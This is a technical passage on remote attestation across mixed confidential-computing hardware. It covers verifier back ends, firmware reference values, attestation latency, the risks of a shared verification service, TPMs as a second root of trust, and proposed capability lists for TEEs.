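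### Writing and auditing the verifier

*Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025) says that the vendors' incompatible designs force developers to focus on the details of confidential computing, and that mistakes in using it can defeat its purpose. Linux 6.7 made some of this work easier by introducing a common way for software to request an attestation report (Phoronix, *Linux 6.7 Adds A Cross-Vendor Solution For Confidential Computing Attestation Reports*). The report is still in the vendor's format, so the verifier needs separate code for each vendor.

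Trustee has 11 such pieces of code, called back ends. Veraison, another open-source framework, has its own overlapping set, so two groups of developers do much of the same work. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues worry most about security, because a back end has to read complicated data that an attacker may have written. Many back ends also depend on large libraries in C and C++, languages in which a small mistake can let an attacker take control of a program.

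Trustee runs all its back ends in the same process. A flaw in the AMD code could therefore let an attacker take over the verifier and approve fake Intel enclaves too. This would be a common-cause failure in the software meant to make mixed hardware safe. An owner can reduce the risk by removing every back end the fleet doesn't use.

No published study seems to measure the engineering hours or audit fees needed to support another platform. The number of back ends gives some idea of the scale, but back ends vary a lot in size and difficulty.

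The problem is harder when enclaves check each other. In a committee such as TeeDAO's, an Intel enclave must be able to verify AMD and Hygon reports, and the others must be able to verify Intel's. With $k$ hardware types, each member needs verification code for all $k$, and this code is in the same enclave as the secret being protected.

### Firmware updates and outages

The verifier rejects any server whose firmware version is not on its list of reference values. The owner therefore has to add the new version before updating any servers, and remove the old version only after updating all of them.

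A fleet with three CPU vendors and NVIDIA GPUs must follow four release schedules. The update order is harder to keep when a security fix is urgent or when a bulletin omits a version number, as AMD's revised BreakFAST bulletin does.

Mixed hardware makes a service more resilient to an outage if the platforms can work independently, but more fragile if the service needs all of them. If a company divides its servers evenly among three CPU platforms, rejecting one platform's firmware removes a third of its capacity. If it has split a key so that all three platforms must take part, the same rejection stops every key release.

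Online verification can also cause outages. Birkholz and colleagues list an unreachable verifier among the ways attestation can fail. In the hypothetical fleet, losing Intel's service would affect only the Intel servers, but losing NVIDIA's could stop every server from proving that its GPU is genuine. NVIDIA's published architecture gives no response time or uptime guarantee for either service, so a model owner who depends on them needs those guarantees in a contract.

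Keeping local copies of certificates and revocation lists reduces this dependence. When Sadri Sinaki and colleagues tested Trustee, its built-in code for TDX and SGX couldn't accept copies sent with the evidence. A verifier using an old revocation list will also accept keys that the vendor has revoked since the list was saved.

### How long the checks take

The calculations themselves are fast. *TEE Anchor* reports that its ownership check added 5.2 milliseconds (36 per cent) to a local TDX verification, which implies that the verification took about 14 milliseconds without the check. For SGX evidence verified through Microsoft's online service, the check added 5.5 milliseconds (4.5 per cent), which implies that the verification took about 120 milliseconds without it. Much of the difference between the two verification times is probably network delay, although the tests also used different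 hardware.

| Operation | Time |
|---|---|
| Verify TDX evidence locally | About 14 ms |
| Verify SGX evidence through Microsoft's service | About 120 ms |
| Obtain a signed report from a virtual TPM | About 300 ms |
| Obtain a signed report from a physical TPM | About 550 ms |
| Attest an Intel CPU and an NVIDIA GPU together | 1.16 s |

The last figure comes from Schambach and colleagues, and *TEE Anchor* quotes the TPM figures from earlier research. The rows include different steps, so their sum isn't the time for a complete connection. None of these tests measured one verifier handling Intel, AMD, AWS and NVIDIA evidence under a realistic load, and there seems to be no public figure for that.

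A one-second delay matters most for a user who opens a new session with each question. But a client can check several enclaves at the same time, so it waits only as long as the slowest check takes.

Reusing results reduces the delay further. In the passport model, as Birkholz and colleagues call it, the enclave gets a signed result from the verifier and presents it to one relying party after another. In the background-check model, each relying party sends the enclave's evidence to the verifier. The passport model needs fewer checks, but if a result is valid for 24 hours, a server that becomes unsafe may keep passing until the result expires. There is no agreed rule on how often to repeat the check. The working group behind MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* was still collecting comments on a draft in August 2026.

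### Rules weak enough for every platform

An owner who wants one policy for the whole fleet may end up requiring only what every platform can provide. SEV-SNP has no equivalent to TDX's cryptographic integrity mode, for example, so a common policy can't require it. The Intel servers might then run in the weaker mode, which leaves their memory open to DDRop.

A verifier that reduces each platform's evidence to "trusted" or "not trusted" can accidentally hide differences between platforms. The relying party needs to know which platform produced the result and which protections were on. The owner can then write a separate policy for each platform and keep the most valuable models off the weaker ones, but separate policies mean more rules to maintain.

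### A common verification service

The simplest remedy for a relying party is to use one service that accepts every vendor's evidence and returns a signed result. The key broker then needs only one format and one public key, and the service's maintainers do the rest of the work once for all their customers.

The signing key of that service then becomes extremely valuable. Take the earlier example of a model's key split among three enclaves, with an invented 0.1 per cent chance that an attacker breaks all three. Suppose that all three accept results from the same verifier, and that there is also a 1 per cent chance of someone stealing the verifier's signing key. The thief could approve a fake server, which would collect all three shares. The risk becomes

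$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.001 \approx 1.1\%$$

which is 11 times higher. Having each share-holder run its own verifier avoids this but triples the maintenance. If all three run the same software, a flaw in it could still defeat them together.

Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a relying party can ask the verifier to attest itself first. This helps against a careless or dishonest operator. But the verifier's enclave must run on some vendor's hardware, and a flaw in that hardware could let an attacker approve servers of every type.

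A customer who wants protection from the cloud company should also not rely on a verification service run by that company, because the company would be deciding whether its own servers are trustworthy. *A cloudy view on trust relationships of CVMs* (2025) argues that public clouds have taken control of parts of the trusted computing base, although the original idea was to rely only on the hardware vendor.

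TrustMee is designed to keep a shared verifier while limiting the damage from faulty code. The evidence comes with a small program for checking it, or with a reference to one. The verifier runs this program in a sandbox based on WebAssembly, a format made for running untrusted code safely in web browsers. The program can't reach the verifier's signing key or the programs for other platforms.

An attacker could supply a program that approves everything, so the verifier records the program's hash and, if the program is signed, the signer's public key. The owner's policy accepts only programs or signers on its list. The verifier must also choose the policy without relying on the program's output, since a malicious program's output could falsely indicate that it checked a TDX report.

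Sadri Sinaki and colleagues ran the same unmodified verifier on evidence from SEV-SNP, TDX and SGX. The sandboxed TDX and SGX checks were 3.3 and 6.7 per cent faster than Trustee's standard checks because they used a different library. With that library, the checks ran about three times faster outside the sandbox than inside it. The sandboxed SEV-SNP check took 3.67 times as long as the standard one, but moving the cryptography outside the sandbox reduced the extra time to less than 3 milliseconds.

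The slowdown seems acceptable for most services. TrustMee moves the work of writing each program to the platform's vendor, but somebody still has to decide whether the program is correct. An approved program with a mistake will produce wrong results for its own platform but shouldn't affect the others.

### Standard formats

The IETF has defined a standard format for attestation claims, the Entity Attestation Token. It is also working on CoRIM, a format for reference values and vendors' endorsements, which was still a draft in early 2026 according to the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*. A common format for reference values would let the owner of the hypothetical fleet process the 21 entries with one set of tools, but the owner would still have to obtain and approve each entry.

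Standard evidence will take longer, because the main CPU designs don't produce these tokens themselves. Standard results may be more useful in the short term, because a verifier can read each vendor's binary format and issue a standard token, as TrustMee does. Birkholz and colleagues similarly say that in the passport model, a common format matters more for results than for evidence, because many relying parties may read the same result.

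The architecture may not fit every design. Sardar, Fossati and Frost argue in *SoK: Attestation in Confidential Computing* that it leaves out local attestation, in which one enclave proves its identity to another on the same machine. TDX's attestation depends on this step.

### A TPM as a second root of trust

An organisation may want evidence that doesn't come entirely from the CPU vendor. A blog post from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) describes a system that adds a physical TPM to each server. A certificate authority chosen by the organisation certifies the TPM's key. The TPM helps certify a virtual TPM inside each confidential virtual machine, and the virtual TPM signs a report on the software. The verifier can check this report alongside the CPU's own report.

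This gives a mixed fleet one certificate chain and one style of software measurement across its CPU platforms. TPMs are cheap and standardised. The system was in production on Hygon CSV, but support for AMD and Intel was still under development. CCxTrust, a research platform, similarly keeps separate roots of trust in the CPU and the TPM and combines their evidence in a single report.

The extra protection depends on requiring both reports and on how independent they are. In the CNCF design, the virtual TPM runs in a privileged part of the same confidential virtual machine, so an attack that exposes the enclave's memory could also expose the virtual TPM's key. The physical TPM's key would stay secret, but that wouldn't protect the model. *TEE Anchor* also warns that TPMs have their own flaws, such as those exploited by TPM-Fail, an attack that didn't need physical access. A TPM therefore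 seems more useful for reducing dependence on one vendor's certificates than for keeping secrets safe after the CPU's protection fails.

### Protocols and capability lists

*Towards Heterogeneous Remote Attestation Protocols* (Wagner et al., 2022) proposes a way for SGX enclaves, TPMs and other trusted hardware to attest to each other directly. Such a protocol can ensure that both ends attest within the same secure connection, but someone still has to interpret each vendor's evidence and keep the reference values current.

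In *A case for Unifying Trusted Execution Environments*, Prévost, Aublin and colleagues (2026) propose FUTEE, a framework that would add a machine-readable list of a TEE's capabilities to its attestation report. They compare this list to CPUID, the instruction programs use to find out which features a processor has. The list might show how much protected memory is available or whether the hardware has counters that only go up. A program could use it to decide whether moving to another type of TEE would lower its security.

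This addresses weak common policies better than the other remedies do. An owner could write one rule, such as "the hardware must detect altered memory", and each platform would pass or fail on its actual features. FUTEE also includes vendor-neutral attestation and a common way for enclaves to communicate. In June 2026 it was still a proposal without published measurements, and its designers ask whether it would just be one more framework.

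Deciding what goes on the list may be the hardest part. Whether TDX "detects altered memory", for example, depends on its integrity mode and on the attacker, so a simple yes or no would mislead. A newly published attack can also remove a capability, so someone other than the vendor would have to keep checking that each entry is still true.
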